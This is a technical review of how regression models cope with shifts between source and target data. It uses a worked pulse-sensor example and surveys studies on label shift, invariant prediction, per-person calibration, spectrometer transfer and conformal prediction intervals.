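In the pulse example, source users with an exertion of y have readings that average 0.4y + 0.6, with a variance of 0.2. If a new group's readings average 7.4, its exertion must average 17 under label shift. The shape of the exertion distribution is much harder to recover than its mean, because a reading x, rescaled as (x − 0.6)/0.4, equals exertion plus noise with a variance of 1.25. This noise blurs the density of exertion, shrinking ripples 10 units apart to 78% of their height and ripples 2 units apart to 0.2%. Recovering the narrower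 ripples would require multiplying what is left of them by about 500, which would also multiply any sampling error of similar width. Such a problem is called ill-posed, because a tiny error in the data can cause a huge error in the solution.

Regularisation keeps the broad features of ω and suppresses the fine ones that the blur has destroyed. Kim and colleagues choose the ω that minimises the squared mismatch between the two sides of the equation plus α times the average of (ω(y) − 1)². If the equation shrinks a component of ω by a factor s, an exact solution multiplies the shrunken component by 1/s, while the regularised solution multiplies it by s/(s² + α). With α = 0.01, the multiplier for a broad feature with s = 0.78 is 1.26 instead of 1.28, and for a fine one with s = 0.002 it is 0.2 instead of 500. The penalty also pulls the weights towards 1, so a very large α amounts to no correction.

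Regularisation cannot supply information that the inputs lack. If the sensor saturates, so that all exertions above 15 produce the same distribution of readings, the readings show how many people are above 15 but not whether they are at 16 or 20. Kim and colleagues state the general condition for a unique solution, which is that no function of y except zero averages to zero at every x. They also assume that every output that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

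Liu and Guo's error bound for the weights ω shrinks in proportion to n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where n is both the number of labelled source examples and the number of unlabelled target inputs, and ι is larger when the inputs carry more information about ω's shape. With the kind of penalty described above, their theorem covers values of ι up to 1. At ι = 1, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. For the final regression to converge as fast as if there were no shift, n must then grow as the square of the number of regression examples, a requirement Liu and Guo call "somewhat stringent". If we ignore constants, estimating the weights for 1,000 regression examples would take a million labelled examples.

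An analyst who wants only an average over the target, such as its mean exertion, does not need an accurate ω. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) builds on their earlier method, which estimates such averages consistently even if the analyst's guess at ω is wrong. The density of the outputs at a value y₀ is approximately the average of a narrow bump function centred on y₀, so the same method can estimate it. Estimating the density at many values gives a better ω, and repeating the procedure with that ω makes the estimates more precise.

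Experiments suggest that modest samples can be enough for a useful correction. In a simulation with one input, ReTaSA reduced the prediction error by about 15% with 100 source examples and 22% with 1,000. Kim and colleagues also used two real datasets. They predicted baseball players' heights from their weights, with outfielders as the target, and the temperature in a Hungarian city from the humidity, training on January to October and testing on November and December. The table gives the average change in mean squared error compared with no adaptation.

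| Method | Height | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the actual target outputs | −12.7% | −35.6% |
| ReTaSA | −6.7% | −19.6% |
| Kernel mean matching | −3.1% | −0.5% |
| L2IWE | +5.9% | +8.4% |

ReTaSA achieved about half of the possible gain in both problems. Kernel mean matching, from *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, barely improved temperature predictions on average, and its results varied enormously from year to year. L2IWE, a method from 2016, made predictions worse. Both problems have very few inputs. When a problem has many, Kim and colleagues replace them with the source model's prediction, a single number, before solving the equation.

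Unlabelled inputs can sometimes refute the label shift assumption. Since every level of exertion produces readings with a variance of 0.2, no mixture of levels can produce a smaller variance. But readings from N(8,1) are compatible with label shift, even though neither user A nor user D satisfies it.

### If the inputs move by a constant or a factor

At any given exertion, user D's readings are 3 higher than a source user's, so P(X|Y) has changed while P(Y) has not. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* handles this case by assuming that P(X|Y) changes only in a restricted way, for instance in location and scale. The analyst shifts and stretches the source inputs until their distribution matches that of the target inputs, keeps the source labels, and refits the model. For D, the analyst adds 3 to every source reading, which corrects for the sensor's fault just as subtracting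 3 from D's readings would.

User A's readings call for the same transformation, which again does harm, because the method assumes that P(Y) is unchanged and A's exertion is higher on average than the source's. The paper has a more general version that also estimates the change in P(Y), and A would need it. But readings from a single sensor do not contain enough information for it. If m is the target's mean exertion and b is the shift in readings at a given exertion, the mean reading of 8 tells us only that

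0.4m + 0.6 + b = 8

There are two unknowns and one equation, so each assumption selects a different solution.

| Assumption | m | b | Corrected line | Error for A | Error for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 17 | 0.6 | 2x + 1 | 1 | 37 |
| Label shift | 18.5 | 0 | 2x + 2.5 | 3.25 | 57.25 |
| Location shift, P(Y) fixed | 11 | 3 | 2x − 5 | 37 | 1 |

All three solutions reproduce the distribution of the readings exactly, so a good fit to the target inputs is no evidence for any of them.

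A second input can provide the missing equation. Suppose the watch also records breathing rate, which depends on exertion in the same way for everyone and is unaffected by the pulse sensor. The average breathing rate then shows that m is 17 for A and 11 for D, and b can be calculated from m. Gong, Zhang and colleagues automate a version of this idea in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*. They assume that the output causes the inputs, look for combinations of inputs whose distribution at a given output is stable after shifting and rescaling, and estimate the change in P(Y) at the same time. If breathing rate depends on exertion differently in the new users, the estimate of m and the correction will both be wrong.

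### If past settings show what tends to vary

Data from several earlier settings can also help choose between explanations. In their work on graphical models, Zhang and colleagues treat each setting as a draw from a common "mother distribution". They divide the joint distribution into parts, learn from the earlier settings which parts change and by how much, and give each changing part its own parameters. The target inputs then make some values of these parameters more plausible than others, and the prediction averages over the plausible values.

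Suppose that sensor offsets and average exertion varied independently among past users, with standard deviations of 3 and 2.5. A unit of exertion raises the reading by only 0.4, so differences in exertion moved the average reading with a standard deviation of 1. The variances from offsets and exertion are therefore 9 and 1, and when a new user's readings are 3 too high, the best estimate attributes 2.7 to the sensor and 0.3 to exertion. The line becomes 2x − 4.25, with an error of 1.6 for D but 28.6 for A. Using data from past users improves predictions for new users who resemble them, but can lead to large errors for those who don't.

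*Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (Matsuno, 2025) makes the stricter assumption that each setting is a mixture of the same few components and that only their shares change. Each component has its own input distribution and its own relationship between input and output. The best prediction at x is then an average of the components' predictions, weighted in proportion to each component's share times its input density at x.

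Suppose that 10% of the source users have a sensor that reads 3 too high. A reading of 6.5 is equally common for accurate and faulty sensors, but the component for accurate sensors predicts 14 and the one for faulty sensors predicts 8. The best prediction at that reading is therefore 13.4 when 10% of sensors are faulty and 11 when 50% are. We can estimate the new share from the readings alone, because their average rises from 5.3 to 6.5. But if the components differ in the way that user B differs from the source users, the readings have the same distribution whatever the shares, and we need labels to detect a change.

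Matsuno's method does use labels. It first separates the past data into components by alternately estimating how likely each example is to belong to each component and refitting the components with those probabilities. After deployment, it keeps the components fixed and adjusts their shares each time a true output arrives. This suits a forecast of hourly bicycle rentals, where the true count is known an hour later, but not a model whose true outputs are never observed.

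Matsuno compared the method with five alternatives on six regression datasets. Its total squared error was 67% lower than the best alternative's on bicycle rentals and 57% lower on electricity use. On three other datasets there was no significant difference, and on the sixth its error was 20% higher. Matsuno simulated the shifts by cutting five blocks of 200 observations out of a run of 4,000 and moving them to the end as test data. The training data therefore included observations from just before and after each test block, so every relationship in the test data had likely occurred in training. The results therefore measure how well the method performs when its assumption roughly holds. User B's drug would violate that assumption if no earlier user had taken it.

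### If the inputs carry traces of a hidden variable

In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a hidden variable reverses the pooled slope. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose the pulse data come from three workplaces, one cool, one mild and one hot. Heat raises the pulse even without extra exertion, and people in the hot workplace work less hard.

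| Workplace | Mean reading | Mean exertion | Line within the workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 2 | 14 | 2x + 10 |
| Mild | 5 | 11 | 2x + 1 |
| Hot | 8 | 8 | 2x − 8 |

Within every workplace, exertion rises by 2 per unit of pulse. But the workplaces with higher readings have lower exertion. If the readings have a variance of 1 within each workplace, a single line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of −0.57. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, three training methods designed for new settings, including invariant risk minimisation, produced a similar error.

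Their first remedy is to give the model summaries of each setting's inputs, such as the mean, standard deviation and quantiles. If M is a workplace's mean reading, all three lines fit the single formula

exertion = 2x − 3M + 16

In a new workplace where the readings average 6.5, the formula gives the line 2x − 3.5. This corrects a change in P(Y|X) without labels from the new workplace. It works if the mean reading still indicates the heat and the heat still has the same effect. An analyst with enough source settings can test this by fitting the formula to all but one of them and predicting the one left out.

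The summaries have the usual limitation that settings with the same inputs receive the same correction. Users A and D both have a mean reading of 8, so the formula gives both of them the hot workplace's line, with errors of 82 for A and 10 for D. Reddy and colleagues' second remedy is a proxy, an additional input that is informative about the hidden variable, such as a thermometer reading. If A exercises in mild weather, the thermometer shows that no correction for heat is needed. In their simulation, a proxy improved predictions beyond what the summaries could achieve. They also prove that when a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the output, the most informative predictions require learning the relationships specific to each setting rather than a single relationship for all of them.

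### If some inputs have a stable relationship with the output

An analyst can also use only the inputs whose relationship with the output stays the same. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, looks for such inputs in data from several settings. For every subset of the inputs, it tests whether the output's distribution given that subset is the same in every setting. It keeps the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. The set of the output's direct causes should pass if the mechanism that produces the output has not changed.

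Anchor regression is a compromise between using all the inputs and using only the stable ones. When the data come in separate settings, it minimises

variance of the residuals within settings + γ × variance of the settings' mean residuals

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ penalises inputs that make the predictions too high in some settings and too low in others.

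Suppose a treadmill sets the workload w, and exertion y is w plus noise of variance 1. The pulse reading x is y plus the sensor's offset and more noise of variance 1. All three variables are measured from their averages. Past settings had offsets of 1 and −1, equally often. Workload has a stable relationship with exertion, but the reading's relationship with exertion changes with the offset. Each method predicts y by adding a fraction of the difference x − w to w. The fraction is 1/3 for pooled least squares, 1/6 for anchor regression with γ = 4, and 0 if the analyst uses workload alone.

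| Offset in the target | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 4 | Workload alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.56 | 1.72 | 1 |

The error with workload alone doesn't rise as the target's offset grows, but it starts out nearly twice as large as the error with both inputs. Leaving out the pulse reduces the error only if the offset is more than 2, which is twice the largest offset in the past data.

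Finding the stable inputs is also difficult. If the workloads have the same distribution in both past settings, so does exertion, and the empty subset also passes the test. Invariant causal prediction then keeps no inputs. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training often does better on realistic benchmarks because of these two problems, weak predictions and stable inputs that the available data cannot identify as stable.

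The best-known evidence comes from Nastl and Hardt, whose study Reddy and colleagues describe. Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs of 16 tabular datasets by their likely causal role. Models that used all the inputs did better than models restricted to causal or arguably causal inputs, both in familiar settings and in new ones. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on some of the same kinds of data. These are their average accuracies for XGBoost, in percent:

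| Inputs | Familiar settings | New settings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 8.2 |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal inputs. The remaining inputs added only 0.3 points in new settings, and they reduced a neural network's accuracy by half a point. These results are strong evidence against being very cautious about which inputs to count as causes, but weak evidence for including every input.

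Defenders of invariance can reply that it protects against larger shifts than these benchmarks contain. The treadmill example supports them, since the model that uses workload alone predicts better once the offset is large enough. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear causal models, large changes in the mechanisms make the candidate models differ widely in target error, which is when causal knowledge is most useful.

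But this reply requires the causal inputs to have a stable relationship with the output, and Reddy and colleagues' results show little sign of that. If the causal models made up for their lower accuracy with stability, they should have lost less accuracy than the others in new settings. They lost more with XGBoost and with three of the four other training methods. With the fourth, accuracy was higher in new settings than in familiar ones for every set of inputs. This does not prove that the causal relationships changed, because accuracy can also drop when the inputs are harder. But a hidden variable would explain the results, since a direct cause can have an unstable relationship with the output if something unrecorded influences both. If so, a larger shift in the hidden variable would harm the causal models too.

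Even when one relationship is stable, discarding the other inputs may waste information. In the treadmill example, the average of x − w in the target equals the sensor's offset. An analyst who trusts the relationship between workload and exertion can estimate the offset from unlabelled data, subtract it from the readings and use both inputs. The error is then 0.5 for any offset, half the error with workload alone. But if the sensor is accurate and a drug raises exertion by 3 at every workload, the average of x − w is again 3. Subtracting it from the readings gives an error of 9.5, compared with 4.6 for pooled least squares and 10 for workload alone.

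A few labels would settle which of these models to use, a choice that Kostin and colleagues study for linear regression. The analyst fits candidate models on different sets of inputs to plentiful source data, then uses n target labels to choose or combine them. If the best candidate's target error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(number of candidates)/n, their procedure does about as well as the best candidate, provided that the source data are sufficient and the inputs have not shifted too far. If the difference is smaller, no procedure can reliably identify the better model, but a wrong choice then adds little error. Simple cross-validation may need a difference of order 1/√n. With 100 labels, and ignoring constants, that is a difference of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for their procedure.

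## What happens when models are reused on new people and instruments

In the pulse example, we know every user's true line. Researchers who reuse a real model have to measure how much error a new person or instrument adds, and their estimate depends heavily on how they split the data into training and test sets.

### Holding out whole people and instruments

A random split assigns each example separately to the training or test set. If every person supplied many examples, nearly everyone will have examples in both sets, and a flexible model can learn to identify people from their signals and fit a separate relationship between input and output for each person.

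Suppose a hundred people wear the pulse sensor, and the shape of the pulse wave identifies the wearer. At any given reading, each person's exertion differs from the source line by a personal offset, with mean zero and variance 9 across people. With a random split, a network could learn all hundred offsets and reach an error of about 1, but its expected error for a new wearer would be about 10. A straight line fitted to the reading alone doesn't use the wave's shape, so its error would be about 10 whether or not the wearer was in the training data.

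To estimate the error for new people, the analyst has to keep all of a person's examples on the same side of the train-test split. Leave-one-person-out testing holds out each person in turn. To estimate the error for a new instrument, the analyst holds out everything that instrument measured. If several instruments measured the same samples, the analyst should also remove the test samples from the other instruments' training data, which would otherwise include the test labels.

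Many studies of cuffless blood pressure monitors, which estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse signal, don't test their models on people left out of training. *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* reports subject-wise validation in 34 of the 86 studies it reviews. Fritzsche and Senner (2026), in *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*, describe a model with average errors of only 3.2 mmHg for systolic and 2.2 mmHg for diastolic pressure, whose developers did not clearly explain how they had divided their data. Another study shuffled 150,000 samples from all its subjects before splitting them. One popular dataset has no patient identifiers, so researchers can't reliably keep patients separate. Some studies still split their data at random. *From PPG to Blood Pressure at the Edge* cuts 500 recordings into 129,276 overlapping windows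 and divides the windows at random, so each recording contributes an average of about 180 windows to the training set and 80 to the test set.

Training on a person's earlier data is legitimate if the device will have such data when it is used. *Peak-Independent Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Using a Smart Sock* therefore runs two tests, one with held-out people to represent first-time users and one with a window-level split to represent users who have already supplied a calibration measurement. The second test is still too easy because its random split also puts windows recorded after the test window in the training set. Fritzsche and Senner's calibration experiments are closer to real use, because the network receives each patient's first three, six or nine segments, with the measured blood pressures, as extra inputs when it predicts the later segments. *Optical methods for cuffless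 blood pressure measurements*, another review, counts a split as leaking if measurements of one person from the same 24 hours appear on both sides.

### Finger-joint angles from muscle signals

Lin and He (2024), in *A rotary transformer cross-subject model for continuous estimation of finger joints kinematics*, report both kinds of test. Ten people grasped objects in six ways, six times each, while 12 skin electrodes recorded muscle activity and a sensor glove recorded the angles of ten finger joints. For each person and grasp, four repetitions were used for training and two for testing. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual angles for five types of network.

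| Network | Trained on this person only | Trained on all ten people | Trained on the other nine | Other nine, then fine-tuned | Other nine, then adversarial calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.674 | 0.539 | 0.420 | 0.526 | 0.663 |
| TCN | 0.729 | 0.646 | 0.423 | 0.631 | 0.701 |
| Transformer | 0.772 | 0.694 | 0.439 | 0.718 | 0.766 |
| CNN-Attention | 0.813 | 0.769 | 0.456 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
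| RoFormer | 0.856 | 0.815 | 0.458 | 0.776 | 0.841 |

When the best network was trained on other repetitions from all ten people, its correlation was 0.815 and it explained 57% of the variance. When the test person was left out of training, the correlation fell to 0.458 and the variance explained fell to 26%.

The gap between the best and worst networks also shrank, from 0.28 on familiar people to 0.04 on new ones. The better designs were evidently better at fitting several known people at once, which helps little with someone the network was not trained on. A developer who compared designs only on familiar people would have greatly overestimated how much the choice mattered for new ones.

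Both forms of calibration used the new person's labels, so the study doesn't show how well alignment works without them. Adversarial calibration, which combines the labels with domain-adversarial matching, did better than fine-tuning for every network. Matching may not be the reason, because fine-tuning updated only one part of the network, while adversarial calibration adjusted a complete copy of it.

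Lin and He used four of the six repetitions both to calibrate a network to a new person and to train one on a single person from scratch. Training from scratch gave a slightly higher correlation than either form of calibration for all five networks. In this experiment, using data from the other nine people shortened the training from 400 passes through the data to 50 but did not reduce the number of labels needed. It might have reduced that number if the new person had supplied only one repetition, but Lin and He did not test this.

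Muscle signals differ greatly in amplitude and frequency between people, even with the same electrode position and movement. Everyone in the study made the same six grasps, so the distribution of angles was probably similar from person to person, but the signals for a given angle differed. This suggests that P(Y|X) changed, as it did for user D. However, nobody has measured how much of the drop came from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in the relationship between signals and angles, and some of the new signals may have been unlike any in the training data.

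The simplest kinds of conditional shift can't explain the drop, because adding a constant to the predictions for a joint, or multiplying them by a positive factor, doesn't change their correlation with the true angles. Recalibrating the offset and slope for each joint would therefore not have raised the correlation.

### Personal ratings of images

The inputs cannot explain why two people give the same image different scores. The 129 raters in *XPASS-Vis* each scored more than 200 artworks, 200 fashion photographs and 200 landscape videos on a scale from 1 to 7. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items that raters agree on, was 0.24 for art, 0.23 for landscapes and 0.19 for fashion. When people scored the same item twice, the two scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the intraclass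 correlation also falls when one person scores everything higher than another. Still, people agree with themselves much more than with each other, so a good part of the disagreement must be stable personal taste.

Here the conditional shift is known, since the expected score for the same image differs from person to person. The researchers measured how much predictions worsened when a model was moved to new people and when it was moved to a new kind of image for the same person. The table averages the results over people and kinds of image. Concordance resembles correlation, but also falls when the predictions have the wrong mean or spread.

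| Ratings used for training | Rank correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's, same kind of image | 0.424 | 0.281 |
| The same, plus 100 by this person | 0.470 | 0.423 |
| Another kind of image only, no adaptation | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| Another kind of image only, with DARE-GRAM | 0.280 | 0.152 |

For a new person, a model of the average rater already puts the images in roughly the right order. Adding 100 of the person's own ratings, and switching to a model that also uses personal traits, improved the order only slightly but raised concordance by half. The personal ratings therefore did much of their correcting on how the person uses the scale, such as scoring generously or avoiding extremes, which are differences in offset and slope like those of users B and C. Part of the gain in concordance may also arise because average scores vary less than any one person's scores, so predictions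 of the average have too small a spread for almost everyone.

Moving to a new kind of image reduced performance more. DARE-GRAM nearly doubled the rank correlation to 0.280, about 60% of what training with target labels achieved, but it recovered only 36% of the concordance. We would expect this if unlabelled images carry some information about which pictures a person will prefer, but none about how generously the person will score them. The alignment method ALDA made performance worse on average, with a rank correlation of 0.077.

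The first and last rows suggest an easier remedy. Other people's opinions of the same kind of image predicted a person's ratings much better (0.424) than the aligned model did (0.280). GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model since replaced by newer versions, reached 0.275 from the image and a description of the person, without any ratings.

The researchers also looked for traits that predict who benefits from alignment. For each person, they subtracted the rank correlation without adaptation from the one with DARE-GRAM, then regressed the difference on the unadapted correlation, age, gender, nationality, education, personality and rating habits. Only the unadapted correlation, which is itself part of the difference, was a significant predictor in more than one of the six transfers between kinds of image.

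The result shows only that the measured traits don't identify the people who benefit, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the benefit is "broad-based". Alignment could harm a third of the raters and still produce the same result if the harm was unrelated to those traits. The analysis does not count the people harmed, and a count would need careful interpretation because each person had 50 test images per kind. With that many images, the standard error of one person's correlation is about 0.14, as large as the average gain.

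### The same sample on two spectrometers

A near-infrared spectrometer measures how a sample absorbs light at hundreds of wavelengths, and a regression model uses this spectrum to predict a property such as moisture content. *BDSER-InceptionNet* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used two public datasets, one of 655 tablets each measured on two instruments and one of 80 corn samples each measured on three. The table gives the root mean squared error on test samples. The linear model is partial least squares, the traditional choice for spectra.

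| Model and correction | Tablets | Corn moisture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, original instrument | 2.66 | 0.045 |
| Linear model, second instrument | 17.18 | 1.565 |
| with slope-and-bias correction | 4.77 | 0.261 |
| with direct standardisation | 6.36 | 0.110 |
| with piecewise direct standardisation | 3.09 | 0.333 |
| Network, original instrument | 2.02 | 0.047 |
| Network, second instrument | 2.02 | 0.251 |
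| Network, calibrated with labels | 1.75 | 0.125 |

In user D's case, the type of shift is known from the design. The samples are the same, so the distribution of outputs is the same, and only the instrument has changed.

For the tablets, the linear model's errors look like a nearly constant offset. Its mean absolute error on the second instrument was 16.85, almost as large as its root mean squared error of 17.18, so the errors must all have been about the same size. If they also had the same sign, subtracting one constant would have reduced the root mean squared error to about 3.3. Slope-and-bias correction, another name for the recalibration of offset and slope, reduced it only to 4.77, apparently because the line fitted to the calibration tablets did not fit the test tablets as well.

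Direct standardisation uses samples measured on both instruments, which the other cases lack, to learn how to convert the second instrument's spectra into the first's. The piecewise version converts each wavelength using only its neighbours. Neither version requires knowing the composition of those samples. In the pulse example, this would mean wearing the new sensor and an original one at the same time. User D's new sensor would read 3 higher than the original and user A's would not, which distinguishes the two without any exertion labels.

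However, the method is not reliable. Direct standardisation was the best correction of the linear model for corn moisture and the piecewise version was the worst, but for tablets the two swapped places. For corn starch on the third instrument, the piecewise version increased the linear model's error from 1.60 to 2.11.

The tablet results also show that how much a change of instrument increases error depends on the model. The change raised the linear model's error more than sixfold but left the network's unchanged at 2.02. The network's features must have been nearly the same for a given tablet on both instruments, so the relationship between features and output also stayed the same. With corn moisture this was only partly true, and the network's error rose fivefold.

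Chen and colleagues calibrated the network with as many labelled samples from the second instrument as they had used to train it on the first (509 tablets or 64 corn samples). They added a penalty called balanced distribution adaptation, which they describe as aligning both marginal and conditional distributions. The "conditional" part compares the overall distribution of the network's predictions on the two instruments, so it does not involve P(Y|X). Since the samples were the same on both instruments, the predictions should have the same distribution, but the penalty made little difference, lowering the tablet error from 1.77 to 1.75.

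Even calibration with labelled data sometimes increased the error. On the third instrument, the uncalibrated network predicted corn protein with an error of 0.094, while the five calibrated versions had errors between 0.099 and 0.120. The corn test set had only 16 samples, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Energy expenditure from another part of the body

Meegahapola, Hassoune and Gatica-Perez (2024), in *M3BAT*, used data from 17 people who rested, cycled and ran while wearing several devices at once. A breathing mask measured their true energy expenditure. The researchers trained networks on earbud data and then applied them to data from a wristband or a headband. Every row of the table, including the first, shows results for people who were not in the training data, so the rise from the first row to the second is the added error from changing the device when the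 person is already new to the model.

| Mean absolute error | Wristband | Headband |
|---|---|---|
| Earbud network used with earbuds | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Earbud network used with the new device | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Aligned by maximum mean discrepancy | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Aligned by domain-adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Aligned by M3BAT | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned with labels from the new device | 0.67 | 0.56 |

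The earbuds have two figures because each comparison uses only the sensors that both devices share. M3BAT is a form of domain-adversarial training that divides the inputs into groups and processes each separately. The groups that differ most between the two devices are pushed hardest to match. Without labels from the new device, M3BAT achieved about four fifths of the improvement that fine-tuning achieved with those labels. The margins are uncertain because each test set had only about five people and the wristband's unadapted error had a standard deviation of 0.15.

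Meegahapola and colleagues aim to correct covariate shift and do not address changes in P(Y|X), but the data suggest that P(Y|X) changed too. When a runner's arm swings, the wrist moves differently from the head, so the same acceleration can go with different amounts of effort in the two places. Between earbuds and wristband, the acceleration features differed by about one standard deviation and the optical pulse features by only about 0.2. These are differences in the inputs, however, and the study did not directly measure the change in P(Y|X).

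Alignment had nearly ideal conditions in this experiment. The same people did the same activities while wearing both devices, so the distribution of energy expenditure did not change. The experiment therefore did not test alignment in cases like user A's, such as when buyers of a new wristband exercise more than the volunteers who tested the earbuds.

### Gaze direction and the angle inside the eye

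A gaze tracker uses a picture of the eye to estimate where a person is looking. The picture shows the direction of the eye's optical axis, but people look along a slightly different line, the visual axis. *GazeShift* (2026) calls the angle between them the kappa angle and explains that personal calibration is necessary because this angle varies from person to person. If two people's kappa angles differ by 3°, their eyes can appear the same in the picture while they look at points about 3 cm apart on a screen 60 cm away. This anatomical difference is a known cause of the problem described for user B.

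The share of the error that comes from this angle is less certain. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026), which describes a toolkit for measuring behaviour from video, also mentions head pose and eyeglass prescriptions as causes of systematic personal errors, but does not separate these causes.

*GazeAgent* (2026) compares three ways of estimating gaze with smart glasses. Meta's general gaze model, without calibration for the wearer, had a median error of 4.96°. The calibration procedure supplied with the glasses reduced this to 3.51°. The study's own method, which calibrates from the wearer's ordinary behaviour without a calibration session, reduced it to 2.61°.

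In the experiment's disturbance condition, the errors were 5.23°, 5.08° and 2.84°, and the supplied calibration lost nearly all of its advantage over no calibration. A correction can stop working for the same person on the same instrument if the conditions change. *GazeShift* recommends recalibrating virtual-reality headsets before every recording, because a headset that slips or sits differently changes the relationship again, even though the kappa angle stays the same.

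### One reference for each person

Even when labels are hard to obtain, it may be feasible to get one. *Blood Pressure Estimation for Hemodynamic Monitoring Using Reduced Photoplethysmography Features* uses the first reference blood pressure available for each intensive-care patient to correct the offset of all later predictions. The study applies the same procedure to its held-out patients, so the test measures how the method would perform on a new patient.

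Electrical recordings from the scalp differ more between people than between one person's alert and tired states. In *Cross-subject EEG driving fatigue detection*, Gao and Lv (2026) therefore average each driver's spectrum over the first 60 seconds of a session and subtract this reference, which needs no label, from everything that follows. The model then predicts vigilance from the changes since the start. In leave-one-person-out tests, the root mean squared error was about 0.20, lower than that of comparable models without the reference. In a separate task of classifying drivers as fatigued or not, the macro-F1 score was 0.655, compared with 0.587 for the best of those models.

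Subtracting a user's average pulse reading improved predictions for user D but worsened them for user A, because the average depends on both the sensor and the exertion. Subtracting a reading from a fixed moment instead avoids this problem if people are in a similar state at that moment. If all users sat still for a minute, user A's sensor would give a normal resting reading and user D's would read 3 too high. But if a driver is already tired at the start, subtracting the opening spectrum removes part of the fatigue the model is supposed to detect. Gao and Lv acknowledge that the driver may not be alert in the first minute.

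### Errors person by person

SeetaPsych's developers tested two gaze models on 58 new adults without calibration and calculated each person's mean error. The first model's errors averaged 5.82 cm across people, but the lowest was only 2.35 cm. The second model's averaged 7.75 cm, and the lowest was 2.29 cm. Reporting only the person with the lowest error for each model would have made the two models look about equally accurate, and much more accurate than they are for most people.

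An improvement in the average can also leave some people worse off. *Deployment-Oriented Session-wise Meta-Calibration for Landmark-Based Webcam Gaze Tracking* (2026) tests a webcam method by holding out each of 15 people in turn and calibrating with 16 labelled points. Refining the method lowered the average error from 9.07° to 8.82°, but raised the standard deviation between people from 0.87° to 1.21°. The error one standard deviation above the average therefore rose slightly, from 9.94° to 10.03°. The difference between the averages is also small for a sample of 15 people, however many images each person supplied.

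A device can meet official accuracy limits and still have the same problem. Fritzsche and Senner apply a standard for blood pressure monitors that requires a mean error within 5 mmHg of zero and a standard deviation of errors of at most 8 mmHg. Suppose a monitor reads 15 mmHg too high on average for one person in ten and is right on average for everyone else, and that each person's readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. Over all readings, the mean error is 1.5 mmHg and the standard deviation is 6.7 mmHg, so the monitor meets both limits. But for one user in ten, it would read a healthy systolic pressure of 125 mmHg as 140 mmHg on average.

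If nearly all the blood pressure readings in a test set are normal, a model can have a low average error and still fail for people whose pressure is very high or very low. Fritzsche and Senner removed readings near the average from their test set until at least 5% of participants had a systolic pressure of 160 mmHg or more and at least 5% had one of 100 mmHg or less.

Collecting more labels per person does not necessarily make errors more equal across people. *Low Latency Gaze Tracking via Latent Optical Sensing* (2026) fine-tunes a small network for each person on points chosen to cover the range of gaze directions. Using more than 12 points changed the average error by no more than 0.33°, while the standard deviation between people was about 1.3°. After 12 points, an analyst would probably learn more by finding out what the people with the largest errors have in common, such as thick glasses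 or a loose headset, than by collecting more calibration points from everyone.

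## Stating how far the predictions can be trusted

A prediction interval is a range, such as an exertion between 9 and 13, given in place of a single predicted number. It is meant to contain the true value a stated fraction of the time, and its coverage is the fraction it actually achieves. After a conditional shift, intervals that had exactly the intended coverage in the source can miss most outcomes, even though the inputs look normal.

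### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, adds intervals to any regression model without assuming a shape for the errors. The split version has four steps, given here for 95% intervals:

1. Fit the model to one part of the labelled data.
2. Predict the other n examples, called the calibration set, and compute the absolute value of each residual.
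3. Sort these values and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus that value.

With 99 calibration examples, k is 95. The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's absolute residual is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will be wide.

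The 95% coverage is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, so it is not guaranteed for any particular person or reading.

### Weighting for a change in the inputs

If the target's inputs are distributed differently from the source's, the target examples are not exchangeable with the source examples. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the coverage guarantee by weighting each calibration residual by the importance weight of its input, w(x), and taking a weighted quantile. The method also includes the new input's weight, which it assigns to an infinite residual. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, the 95% interval is infinite.

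"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighted conformal intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases, but only 82.2% after the test set was resampled to shift its inputs. Weighting the calibration data to match the shifted inputs raised coverage to 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Resampling by input left P(Y|X) unchanged, so these results don't show whether weighting would maintain coverage if P(Y|X) changed.

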